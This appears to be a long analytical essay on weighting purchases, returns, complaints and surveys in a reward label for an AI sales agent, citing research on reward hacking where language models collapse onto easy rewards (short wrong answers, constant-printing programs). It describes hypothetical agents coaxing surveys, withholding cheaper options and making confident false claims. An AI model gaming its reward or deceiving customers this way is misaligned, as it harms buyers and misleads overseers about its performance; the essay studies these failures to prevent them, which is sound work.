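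Facebook had already cut the weight of an angry reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and it cut the weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. The weight had lowered the quality of what users saw for three years, apparently without being needed for engagement, and Facebook took much longer to find out that it was wrong than to change it.

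Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt studied a similar choice for human staff in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (1994). In their mathematical model, employees divide their effort between work that only helps current sales and work with lasting benefits, and they may care less about the future than the firm does. Paying them partly by customer satisfaction can correct this, because satisfied customers buy more later. The share of pay that should be tied to satisfaction depends on how short-sighted the employees are and how precisely the firm can measure satisfaction.

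Nothing that happens after day H affects an AI agent's score, so the agent is at least as short-sighted as a salesperson who plans to leave next month. That is a reason to weight surveys heavily. But most customers don't answer them, and those who do may not be typical, which is a reason to weight surveys lightly.

### Fitting weights to a long-term outcome

A firm with several years of records can estimate the weights instead. It picks an outcome it cares about, such as a customer's spending over the next two years, and uses regression to estimate how much each early signal changes the predicted outcome. If a purchase raises predicted spending by £50 and a complaint lowers it by £150, one complaint should offset three purchases.

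The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a formal version of this called the surrogate index. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) describes it as a function of early signals and characteristics recorded at the start, defined through a regression. Researchers run the regression on older data that include the long-term outcome, then apply the function to a new experiment in which that outcome hasn't happened yet. The function need not be a weighted sum, since a machine-learning model can also reduce many signals to one number.

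Athey and colleagues found that they could have estimated a California job-training programme's effect on average employment over nine years using only employment data from the first year and a half of the experiment. The standard errors would have been 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data.

The method assumes surrogacy, which means that once the early signals and starting characteristics are known, the treatment somebody received doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. For a shop, the treatment is the version of the agent. If two customers have the same background, and both bought, kept the product, didn't complain and gave the same survey score, the method assumes they have the same prospects whichever version they talked to.

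*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) sets out conditions that together ensure that an index of early signals captures a treatment's effect on a later outcome. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early signals, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the treatment and the outcome, or both the signals and the outcome. A new agent that sells needless warranties breaks the first condition, because the index counts customers who don't complain as contented buyers. Unmeasured loyalty can break the second. If loyal customers are more likely both to answer surveys kindly and to come back, the regression will give surveys too much weight, and an agent that raises survey scores won't bring back as many customers as the index predicts.

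A firm can partly check this by seeing whether, in old A/B tests with long follow-up, the versions that raised the index also raised the long-term outcome. Agreement across many tests would be good evidence for versions that resemble the old ones, but weaker evidence for an agent trained on the index itself, which may raise it in ways that no earlier version tried. The job-training participants were looking for work and had no reason to raise the index. The long-term outcome is also usually a commercial one, so even an index that predicted it perfectly would only identify which conversations lead to spending.

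### Why fitted weights expire

Fitted weights describe how people behaved when the firm collected the data. In credit scoring, for example, a borrower who uses little of her credit limit may be a safer risk, so the score rewards low use. But a borrower can improve this figure by spreading her spending over several cards, which doesn't make her any less likely to default (Ball, 2019, *Scoring Strategic Agents*).

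Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple model of what happens next. A designer wants to estimate a hidden quality η from data x. The people or programs being scored inflate the data more when the designer gives it a higher weight β:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is gaming ability, which varies between agents, and m measures how easy the data is to manipulate in general. For example, several suppliers might offer a shop rival sales agents. The data x is an agent's average survey score, and η is the score it would get if it never pleaded for five stars. The more the shop relies on surveys, the more the agents plead, and some are better at it than others.

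In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and m is 1. Data from before anyone had a reason to game supports a weight of 1. Once the firm uses that weight, the agents respond by gaming, and a new regression gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1²) = 0.5. The lower weight discourages gaming and makes the surveys more informative, so the next regression gives 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The weight settles at about 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it.

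### Allowing for gaming in advance

Constant refitting leads to a weight of about 0.68, but the best weight in this example is about 0.59. With a suitable constant added to the estimate, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The error is 1 at the original weight of 1, the same as if the firm ignored the surveys. It falls to about 0.32 at 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the firm's current data, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy on that data and immediately reduces gaming.

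Most of the improvement in this example comes from noticing the gaming. The last step, to a survey weight of 0.59, adds less and is harder to maintain, because a new regression run at that weight would support 0.74. The firm's analysts would report that it was giving its surveys too little weight, and the firm would have to ignore that finding.

Ball extends the theory to scores with several components. Distortion does harm when some agents can distort a component more than others can. If all agents can distort it equally, the firm can subtract the distortion. For example, inflating every agent's survey average by 0.2 points leaves the ranking unchanged. In the case Ball analyses most fully, each component before distortion equals quality plus its own independent error. A component should then get less weight if it is less accurate or if agents differ more in their ability to distort it.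 Compared with a regression on the distorted data, the best score gives some components less weight and others more, so that the score stays right on average.

For a label such as L, the relative weights of the components matter more than their overall size. Halving every weight leaves the ranking of conversations unchanged, and GRPO cancels the halving completely when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Moving weight from surveys to returns does change what the agent learns.

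In these models, a component that agents can manipulate should get less weight than its predictive power suggests if agents differ in their ability to game it and that ability is either unrelated to how well they serve customers or greater among those who serve them well. The firm must also be able to resist refitting the weights. Frankel and Kartik identify exceptions. If the worst agents are the keenest gamers and manipulation is mild, the best weight can be higher than the original one, because gaming moves bad agents' scores closer to those of good agents, and the remaining gaps in the data reflect larger gaps in quality. The conclusion can also reverse if the firm values the ability that raises the score. For example, an agent who gets better surveys by calling customers to help them set up a new printer is doing something useful, and a heavier survey weight would encourage it.

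Both models assume that the designer only wants accurate estimates and that manipulation produces nothing of value. Training an agent is different because the weights also determine what it does to customers. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies a closer case, in which producers adapt their content to the weights that a recommender system, such as a social media feed, gives to user behaviours. The paper considers how faithfully each behaviour reflects what the user values, how hard it is for producers to manipulate, and how noisy the system's predictions of it are. In its model, users benefit when the system gives more weight to behaviours that are faithful and less noisy, while producers as a group benefit from more weight on behaviours that are faithful and hard to manipulate.

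Each of the four sales signals has a weakness. For example, complaints reflect customer outcomes fairly accurately but are rare and therefore noisy, while survey answers are more common but easy to influence.

To apply this, the firm has to know how easily its agent can move each component, and it can't learn that from old records. It could train two copies of the agent with different survey weights and follow both sets of customers for a year. If the copy with the heavier survey weight gets better survey scores but no more repeat business, it probably gained the extra points by gaming the survey. Ball cites a field experiment in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it, so this work can be worthwhile in practice.

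## Whether optimisation concentrates on the cheapest component

A customer may read ten messages before she loses patience, so each message a sales agent uses to ask for five stars is one it can't use to ask what she needs. Economists model this as an agent dividing a fixed amount of effort between activities. A language model doesn't get tired, so when the sales agent is a language model, effort means messages, the customer's attention, and the share of replies that goes to each tactic.

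Suppose one unit of effort on component i raises it by gᵢ, and the label multiplies that rise by the weight wᵢ. If the agent has one unit of effort in total and spends e₁ on the first component and e₂ on the second, the label gains

w₁g₁e₁ + w₂g₂e₂, where e₁ + e₂ = 1

Moving a small amount of effort d from the first component to the second changes the gain by d × (w₂g₂ − w₁g₁). If w₂g₂ is larger than w₁g₁, the move increases the gain, and each further move of the same size increases it by the same amount, so the agent ends up putting all its effort into the second component. With more components, all the effort goes to the one with the largest w × g, which is the cheapest in the sense that it raises the label most per unit of effort.

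In an invented example, an agent can either match products to customers more carefully or coax customers into giving better survey scores. A unit of effort adds 0.3 to the weighted label if it goes to matching and 0.5 if it goes to coaxing. An agent with one unit of effort that maximises the label will put it all into coaxing, and the label will gain 0.5. Without surveys in the label, the agent would have put that effort into matching, and the label would have gained only 0.3. Including surveys therefore raises the label but prevents the improvement in matching, even if survey scores were a fair guide to satisfaction before the agent began to coax customers.

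### Diminishing returns spread the effort

Real tactics rarely pay at a constant rate. The first request for a rating probably works better than the fifth, and the first question about a customer's needs is more useful than the tenth. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the agent maximises

0.3√e₁ + 0.5√e₂

At the best split, a little more effort would earn the same on either activity, so 0.3 ÷ √e₁ = 0.5 ÷ √e₂. Effort is then proportional to the squares of 0.3 and 0.5, which are 0.09 and 0.25, so 26% goes to matching and 74% to surveys. Customers get √0.26, or about 51%, of the benefit they would get if all the effort went to matching.

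The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. The table uses the same 0.3 and 0.5 but raises effort to different powers.

| Returns to effort | Share on matching | Share on surveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort to the power 0.1 | 36% | 64% |
| Effort to the power 0.5 (square root) | 26% | 74% |
| Effort to the power 0.9 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Constant returns | 0% | 100% |

Curvature also determines how effort shifts when the firm changes a weight. With constant returns, cutting the survey weight by 39% has no effect, but cutting it by 41% moves all the effort to matching. With square-root returns, halving the survey weight raises matching's share of effort from 26% to 59%. A firm that lowers a weight twice and sees no change therefore can't tell from this whether it is close to a threshold.

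Capping a component can also limit concentration. A top survey score adds only 0.5 to L, so once most customers give one, further coaxing adds little to L and the agent gains more from matching. This assumes the agent can still return to good matching by then.

### Bonuses that draw effort away from unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and staff respond strongly to bonuses. In their model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the firm pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to noisy measures of performance. A bonus for one task reduces work on the others if more work on that task makes further work on the others harder for the worker.

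In their starkest case, a client can measure how quickly a building contractor finishes but not how carefully he works. The best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result requires that how burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total attention, that he would give the job some attention without a bonus, and that the job is worthless to the client if he takes no care.

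For a sales agent, the equivalent of a flat fee would be to skip training on the label and rely on whatever helpfulness the agent has from its general training. That makes sense only if the agent already serves customers fairly well without that training and the label leaves out something essential. It also matters whether the tasks compete. If asking about a customer's needs improves both her survey score and the match between her and the product, a bonus for survey scores encourages the agent to ask.

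### When good service moves several components

So far each activity has affected one component, but good service affects several. A customer who gets the right boots is more likely to buy them, keep them and praise the agent. Kleinberg and Raghavan study this case in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, an agent divides effort between activities, and each activity contributes to some observable features at fixed rates. A feature may rise by less and less as the total contribution to it grows. The designer can't observe the activities, so the score depends only on the features.

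They find that the designer can induce an activity only if no mix of other activities would raise every feature at least as much for less effort. This condition is also sufficient when the designer is limited to scores that never fall when a feature improves. If any such score can induce the activity, a weighted sum can too.

The table gives invented yields, in points per unit of effort before weighting. "Kept goods" is the return component, reversed so that higher is better.

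| Activity | Purchases | Kept goods | Surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better matching | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pressure to buy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Coaxing surveys | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the label contains only purchases and surveys. An agent that splits its effort equally between pressuring customers to buy and coaxing good survey scores gains 4 points on each component, while matching customers to suitable products gains 3 points on each. Matching is then never the best use of effort, whatever the weights. If the firm adds kept goods and weights all three components equally, matching earns 9 points, while pressure or coaxing earns 8. The composite works in this case because matching raises all three components and each trick raises only one.

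The advantage disappears if every component has its own strong trick. If pressure and coaxing each yielded 12 points, and a hidden return form added 12 to kept goods, an agent could spend a third of its effort on each and gain 4 points everywhere. No weights would then make matching worthwhile. A firm choosing components should therefore look for at least one that responds to good service but not to low-effort tricks.

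*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that Kleinberg and Raghavan assume effort has linear costs and agents always work to raise their scores. It instead allows curved costs, which spread effort much as diminishing returns do. If the squares of the two efforts must add up to 1, the agent in the first example puts 37.5% of its effort into matching, even though each activity raises L at a constant rate. The paper also considers agents that only want a good chance of passing a test. Similarly, a supplier who earns a fixed fee once its agent's average L reaches a target has little reason to coax more surveys afterwards. Reinforcement learning has no such target, so it keeps raising L until the engineers stop the run.

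### Omitted attributes and repeatable rewards

In the simple model, the agent puts no effort into a component with a weight of zero, but an agent can also actively reduce such a component. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where the things a person values draw on limited resources and the agent's reward covers only some of them. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

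An agent can harm customers by taking resources from whatever the reward omits. For example, it could cut its explanation of a credit agreement from six sentences to one and use the other five for selling. The extent of the harm depends on how long the optimisation lasts and how much the customer can lose. A borrower can lose far more than the price of the product, whereas the loss from buying a £15 lamp is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the outcome improves if the reward can refer to everything the person values, or if that person can update the reward over time.

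A component can also be easy to optimise because the agent can collect its reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an intermediate goal that matters only because it leads to a final goal worth M points. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer mistakenly gives M/20 points for each step at the intermediate goal, and a full cycle takes more than about 20 steps, the best policy is to stay at the intermediate goal because this yields more points per step than completing the cycle.

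A shop could make this mistake by surveying customers after every chat and adding up each customer's scores. With the weights in L, one good sale with a top survey earns 1.5 points. An agent that pleasantly answers only half of each question, so that the customer comes back four times without buying, could earn 2.5 points from five top surveys. Counting one survey per customer would prevent this without changing the weight.

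### The more reliable reward wins

Li and colleagues, whose models learned to answer maths problems in nine tokens, prove a result that explains such failures. In their model, a response can earn a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. The learner has three actions, with these chances of each outcome:

| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
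| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursue neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Pursue the primary reward | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance of earning the primary reward when joint success doesn't occur. The aggregation rule f is symmetric, so a correct long answer scores the same as a wrong short one. Pursuing the auxiliary reward then has a higher expected score than pursuing the primary reward, by

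(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Both actions earn both rewards equally often. In the remaining cases, pursuing the auxiliary reward always earns one reward, while pursuing the primary reward earns neither with probability 1 − ρ. The gap in expected reward is how often that failure occurs overall, multiplied by the value of one reward.

Li and colleagues prove that whenever η and ρ are both below 1, expected GRPO updates eventually make the learner pursue the auxiliary reward every time, wherever training starts. The scoring rule must be symmetric, must never lower the score for an extra reward, and must give a higher score for one reward than for none. The proof covers a single prompt and leaves out the random variation in real training.

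The gap in the label can be very small. If η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and f adds the rewards, pursuing the auxiliary reward scores 1.10 on average and pursuing the primary reward scores 1.01. But if the designer cares nine times as much about the primary reward, the true value is 0.19 for pursuing the auxiliary reward and 0.83 for pursuing the primary one. Choosing the auxiliary reward therefore raises the label by 0.09 but loses more than three-quarters of the true value.

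A small gap or a highly compatible pair of rewards can slow the takeover. With η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, the calculation took about a million updates from one starting point, and a firm's training run might end long before that.

### What the result implies for L

L isn't symmetric, because a purchase earns 1 point and a top survey 0.5. In Li and colleagues' model, ordinary policy-gradient training (GRPO without the division by the standard deviation) favours the primary reward only if the auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, is below ρ. In maths, ρ might be 0.9 for an easy problem. In the shop from the previous section, 10% of conversations end in a purchase. If that is the success rate of honest selling, ρ is 0.1, and the survey weight of 0.5 is five times the limit.

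The model overstates the risk because, in it, pursuing the auxiliary reward always succeeds, whereas many customers ignore surveys however nicely the agent asks. Suppose an agent can either sell honestly, with a 10% chance of a purchase, or coax the customer for a top survey score, which works with probability q but never produces a purchase. If honest selling earns no survey credit, coaxing has the higher expected reward only when 0.5 × q exceeds 0.1, which means q must exceed 20%.

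GRPO can make this worse by erasing weights, as the previous section described. In Li and colleagues' calculations, when the two rewards were incompatible and ρ was 0.2 or lower, the learner ended up pursuing the auxiliary reward even if it had started out mostly pursuing the primary one. This happened at every auxiliary weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight.

### Experiments with language models

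Li and colleagues tested their result by training models on maths and programming. The table shows the share of test problems that Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, solved within four attempts. "Gated" refers to their remedy.

| Second reward | Correctness alone | Rewards added | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths answer under 200 tokens | 63.4% | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Negative maths answer | 63.4% | 4.1% | 63.2% |
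| Program runs in under 60 milliseconds | 59.3% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Program exits within 3 milliseconds | 59.3% | 10.8% | 58.5% |

Two of these second rewards are reasonable, since a correct solution can be short and a correct program can be fast. But the model mostly learnt to produce short guesses and fast, incorrect programs. No correct program in the test finished within 3 milliseconds, so a model could earn the reward for finishing that quickly only by failing the task. Some programs printed a constant without reading the input.

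Larger models didn't reliably avoid the problem. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for both correct answers and negative answers was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model. A sales agent that behaves well early in training could fail in the same way later.

A model can avoid collapsing onto the easier reward if it finds a way to earn both. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the sum of a reward for correctness and a reward for answers under 128 tokens, learnt to do some reasoning within the limit. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%, below the 76.6% it reached when trained on correctness alone.

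### Gating the easy reward

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the auxiliary reward only if the response also earns the primary one. For two rewards, the score is

primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, as in the experiments, a short correct answer scores 1, a long correct answer 0.5, and any wrong answer 0. The incentive to be brief remains, but a short wrong answer scores no higher than a long one. Compared with training on correctness alone, gating shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by 44% in the brevity experiment and lowered its success rate by about five percentage points.

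This differs from taking the smaller of the two rewards, which gives nothing for a long correct answer. The smaller-reward rule also led to collapse in several experiments. On the task that rewarded negative answers, only about 5% of problems had a negative correct answer, so the rule rarely gave the model credit for solving the others.

To choose the primary reward, called the anchor, Li and colleagues briefly trained a separate copy of the model on each reward and measured how far each copy's responses moved from those typical of the original model. They chose the reward whose copy moved least, because exploiting a loophole often means learning a behaviour the original model almost never showed. On the Qwen models, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so correctness was the anchor every time.

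A firm could use a purchase that the customer keeps as the anchor. Survey scores would then count only for customers who bought something and kept it, so an agent couldn't gain anything by coaxing high scores from people who were only browsing. However, a customer whom the agent talked out of buying a weak laptop would contribute nothing, even if she gave the top survey score. L gives 0.5 in that case, which is the only credit it gives for honest advice not to buy.

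The gate also leaves the anchor open to gaming. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that changes the model only slightly may still not match the true objective, and that their method requires one reward that deserves priority. A correct maths answer meets that requirement much better than a purchase the customer keeps.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a similar shift during training. They gave a model equal rewards for a correct maths answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

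The length reward gave full credit for any answer up to 2,800 tokens, so the model had plenty of room to reason. It still shifted to much shorter answers that had the right format but were often wrong. Yuan and colleagues describe how this can become self-sustaining, because once most sampled answers are short and wrong, few correct ones remain for training to reinforce. Capping the easy rewards doesn't necessarily return the model to the hard one, even though an agent that could freely reallocate its effort would turn to it.

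The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. Each component's weight depends on the product of three quantities. The first increases as the component's average falls further below the average of all components, the second as the component varies more relative to its own average, and the third when the component stagnates or declines. The method then scales the weights so that they average 1. When format and length are nearly perfect and accuracy is low, accuracy gets most of the weight.

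The results varied considerably between models. These figures are averages over three sets of maths problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and measure | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy | 55.92 | 37.53 | 60.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, format | 25.58 | 94.36 | 70.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, length | 56.42 | 94.18 | 69.34 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy | 8.49 | 15.87 | 18.60 |
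| DeepSeek-Math-7B, format | 19.93 | 97.80 | 97.19 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, length | 68.51 | 97.80 | 97.12 |

Equal weights brought format and length scores close to their maximum for both models. Accuracy fell by about 18 points for Qwen3-4B but nearly doubled for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Optimisation can therefore favour easy components without harming the hard one. The models probably differed because Qwen3-4B already solved many problems through long reasoning and lost some of that ability when its answers became shorter, while DeepSeek-Math-7B had little such ability to lose. However, on the hardest set, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0 with equal weights.

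For Qwen3-4B, the average of the three measures was 75.35 with equal weights and 66.75 with adaptive weights. A firm choosing between the models by composite score would have picked the one that solved far fewer problems.

The same contrast appeared when models were rewarded for correctness and citations in answering questions from supplied documents. On one set of questions, weighting the two rewards equally raised Qwen3-4B's correctness from 52.10 to 58.75 and its citation score from 57.89 to 82.76. On another set, its citation score rose from 38.99 to 44.62, but its correctness fell from 22.17 to 18.00. In one case, a model cited the document that contained the answer but described a government department instead of answering the question.

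Yuan and colleagues also rewarded models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence in ordinary conversation. These rewards were strongly correlated, and all three rose when weighted equally. For Qwen3-4B, helpfulness rose from 55.10 to 78.50, correctness from 55.25 to 77.23 and coherence from 63.37 to 81.02. Adaptive weights improved the overall average by only about half a point. This supports the idea that concentration matters less when the same behaviour earns every reward. But the same scoring model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the gains may include behaviour that raises that model's scores without improving the responses.

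The main results came from single training runs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but practitioners have run into similar problems. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a training run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and describes replacing a search agent's linear reward with one gated on correctness. The book also includes a case in which training on a single reward collapsed but training on several did not, so removing components is not always safer.

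### From maths and code to customers

These experiments are good evidence that a sum of reasonable rewards can lead a language model to neglect the one that matters most. They are weaker evidence about which component a sales agent would concentrate on, because the researchers chose the easy reward themselves and could check every answer for correctness. A firm has to find out which signal is easy, and it has no comparable check on customer value.

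The model also fully controls the length of its own answers, while customers decide whether to buy, complain or answer a survey, so customer signals are harder to move and less predictable. Customers may also resist a tactic once they have seen it several times, which would make it less effective and spread the agent's effort. However, a sale is often less likely than a correct answer to a maths problem, so ρ is low, which favours the easier reward in Li and colleagues' model.

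The remedies also rely on knowing what matters. Adaptive weighting assumes that a low score means neglect, so it raises the weight of whatever is lagging. In the previous section's shop, 10% of conversations end in a purchase, 99% have no return and 99.8% have no complaint. Applied to these three components with default settings and no recent change, Yuan and colleagues' formula would give purchases about 58 times as much weight as complaints. This would push the agent to sell harder, even though purchases score low because most people who visit a shop don't buy anything.

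### The easiest signal for a sales agent

There is no published example of an agent trained on all four signals, so we have to infer which is easiest to improve from how much room each leaves for improvement and how the agent could use that room. The table shows what L would record for 1,000 conversations in the same invented shop, where 50 customers answer the survey, 40 with the top score and 10 with the lowest.

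| Component | Contribution to L | Most it could still add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | +100 | 900 |
| Returns | −10 | 10 |
| Complaints | −4 | 4 |
| Surveys | +15 | 485 |

An agent that eliminated every complaint would gain only 4 points, the same as from four extra purchases. Unless the agent sells something that customers often return or complain about, optimisation will mostly affect purchases and surveys.

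Survey scores are probably easier to raise than sales if the agent can influence who answers. The agent could add 20 points by persuading 40 of the 950 silent customers, about one in 24, to give the top score, or by making 20 extra sales, an increase of a fifth. The chatbot in the first section raised sales by less than that, even compared with no service at all. Pressuring customers to buy may also lead to returns and complaints, which reduce the gain, while an extra top survey score brings no automatic deduction.

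If an independent system sends the survey a week later, purchases are the more likely target. The agent can still be charming, but it can't ask when the customer is happy or keep asking until she agrees. It has much more control over what she believes when she decides to buy. Which signal is easiest to raise may therefore depend as much on who sends the survey as on each signal's weight in the label.

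### Testing for the easy signal

A firm could adapt Li and colleagues' method by training a separate copy of its agent on each signal, using the same number of conversations for each. It would record how quickly the chosen signal improved and how the other three changed. It would also need a separate measure of customer value, such as interviews with a random sample of customers several weeks later. A signal that improves quickly while the interviews show no benefit is a likely target for gaming.

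The firm would have to keep sales steady when testing returns and complaints, since an agent that sells nothing has no returns. It also shouldn't rely only on how far each copy moves from the original model. Language models are trained on a lot of advertising, so they may already tend towards a pushy sales style. Training on purchases could then encourage misleading promises without making the agent's replies very different from the original model's.

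The firm should record each component's contribution separately during training on the full label. If L rises by 30 points per 1,000 conversations and 28 of those points come from surveys, the agent is concentrating on surveys, though the interviews are still needed to tell coaxing from better service. Testing several survey weights, rather than the two compared in the previous section, would show whether the agent shifts its effort gradually or suddenly at a threshold. The firm would need to continue these checks throughout training, because the 30-billion-parameter model in Li and colleagues' experiment showed no obvious problem for most of its run.

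## Harms that all four signals miss together

When the errors in the four components have equal variance, averaging the components halves the error of a single one only if those errors are independent. If one misunderstanding makes every component too high, the average is too high as well.

How much averaging helps depends on r, the correlation between any two of the errors. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives

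variance of the average error = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If four signals each have error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error variance of their average is 0.25 s² when r is 0 and 0.625 s² when r is 0.5. Adding more signals of the same kind can't bring it below r × s². When r is 0.5, averaging a hundred signals gives 0.505 s², slightly more than the 0.5 s² from two signals with uncorrelated errors.

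### Why optimisation is worse than noise

The formula describes the error in a typical score, but the highest score has a larger error because of regressional Goodhart. Suppose a firm scores many versions of its agent by averaging four signals and keeps the best one. Assume that customer value and each signal's error vary equally between versions and follow normal distributions. If the errors are unrelated, customer value accounts for 80% of the winner's lead over the average version. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, customer value accounts for 62%, the shared part of the error for 31%, and the signals' separate errors for 8%. With a hundred signals, the separate errors almost disappear, but the shared part still makes up a third of the lead.

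Customers would still gain from that selection, because most of the lead is real. But the calculation assumes that large shared errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies, and an agent can learn a behaviour that produces such an error in every conversation.

For example, a shop offers phone contracts at £20 and £30 a month, and the cheaper one is enough for most people. An agent that describes both sells 10 contracts per 100 conversations, because some customers leave to think it over, while an agent that never mentions the cheaper contract sells 12. The customers like their contracts, keep them, and give the same survey scores as before, so L rises by at least 2 points per 100 conversations. Anyone who needed only the cheaper contract pays £240 too much over two years.

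If the old agent left out the cheaper contract once in a thousand conversations, the omission would hardly affect the correlation between L and customer value in the firm's records, but training could still make such omissions the agent's normal behaviour.

### Customer belief as the common cause

Purchases, returns, complaints and survey answers all depend on what the customer believes at the time. She returns a product if she thinks she would be better off without it, complains if she thinks the firm has treated her badly, and answers a survey according to how she thinks things went. If she doesn't know that she is overpaying or that a better option exists, and never finds out, she buys the product, keeps it, doesn't complain and gives a high rating.

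Suppose customers notice one in five harmful sales. A customer who notices has a 50% chance each of returning the product, complaining and giving a low survey score, independently of the other two. Each signal then catches 10% of harmful sales. Three independent signals that each caught 10% would together catch 27%, but these three catch only 17.5% because they all depend on the customer noticing the harm. With ten signals instead of three, the totals would be 65% if they were independent and just under 20% if they all depended on the customer noticing.

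The agent can influence whether customers notice that a sale has harmed them. If a change in its wording reduces the share of harmed customers who notice from one in five to one in twenty, returns, complaints and low ratings from harmful sales all fall by three-quarters. The firm might mistake this for three separate pieces of evidence that its service has improved.

Language models are good at persuading people, including of false claims. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; current version covers experiments up to October 2025) describes a quiz with financial incentives in which models steered people towards particular answers more effectively than human persuaders did. In tasks built around cognitive illusions, models that argued for wrong answers made people less accurate than a control group.

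Another experiment in the survey found that hesitations and disclaimers made people trust a chatbot less and made it less persuasive. A sales agent may therefore make more sales and get higher survey scores by confidently saying that a phone's warranty covers water damage than by admitting it isn't sure. Most customers will never find out whether the claim was true, because their phones won't get water damage.

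### Credence goods

Buyers can judge a shirt's colour before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third category, now known as credence goods, whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. If a garage replaces a part that was working, the car runs well afterwards, so the driver has no reason to suspect anything and might recommend the garage.

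Car repair also offers evidence that sellers respond to what buyers know. In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2013) ran a large field experiment in which callers asked repair shops for quotes. The shops adjusted their initial quotes depending on whether callers seemed well informed, poorly informed or uninformed about market prices. Callers who mentioned a higher expected price got higher quotes.

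A caller who expects a high price and then pays it has little reason to complain. The experiment covered quotes, not needless repairs or how customers felt afterwards, so it is evidence that sellers use customers' ignorance, but not that this ignorance keeps customers satisfied. An AI sales agent could easily use that ignorance too. Asking about a customer's budget is ordinary good service, and the agent also learns from the answer roughly how much she is prepared to pay.

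Many everyday products are partly like this. A customer can tell within a day whether her new headphones work, but not whether a pair at half the price would have suited her equally well. Food supplements, insurance and antivirus subscriptions are even harder to judge. The customer usually can't see what would have happened without the conversation.

### Higher prices with equal or better ratings

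Negotiation experiments come closest to testing this, because the price shows part of what the customer lost. In *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) built a prototype agent that used a language model to negotiate phone plan sales for a company. In tests with human participants, it reached agreements at better prices than a version without a language model.

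According to Noels and colleagues, those prices were significantly higher, yet participants rated the language-model agent as fairer and were more inclined to return. The study's abstract confirms the higher prices but doesn't mention fairness or intentions to return, so the evidence for those two findings is the survey's summary.

If the summary is right, the customers who paid more would also have given better survey scores. L counts a purchase as 1 at any price, so the label would have risen. Even a firm that fitted its weights to expected repeat business might have concluded that the agent whose customers paid more served people better. A more favourable reading is that the language model explained the plans more clearly and customers valued that. A pleasant negotiation also has some value. But the experiment compared two designs without training either for higher ratings. Such training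 would presumably have widened any gap between the ratings and what customers got for their money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a related case in much more detail. In December 2025, the company had 69 employees list belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, each with a budget of $100, then negotiated for them without human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one led to real exchanges. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5.

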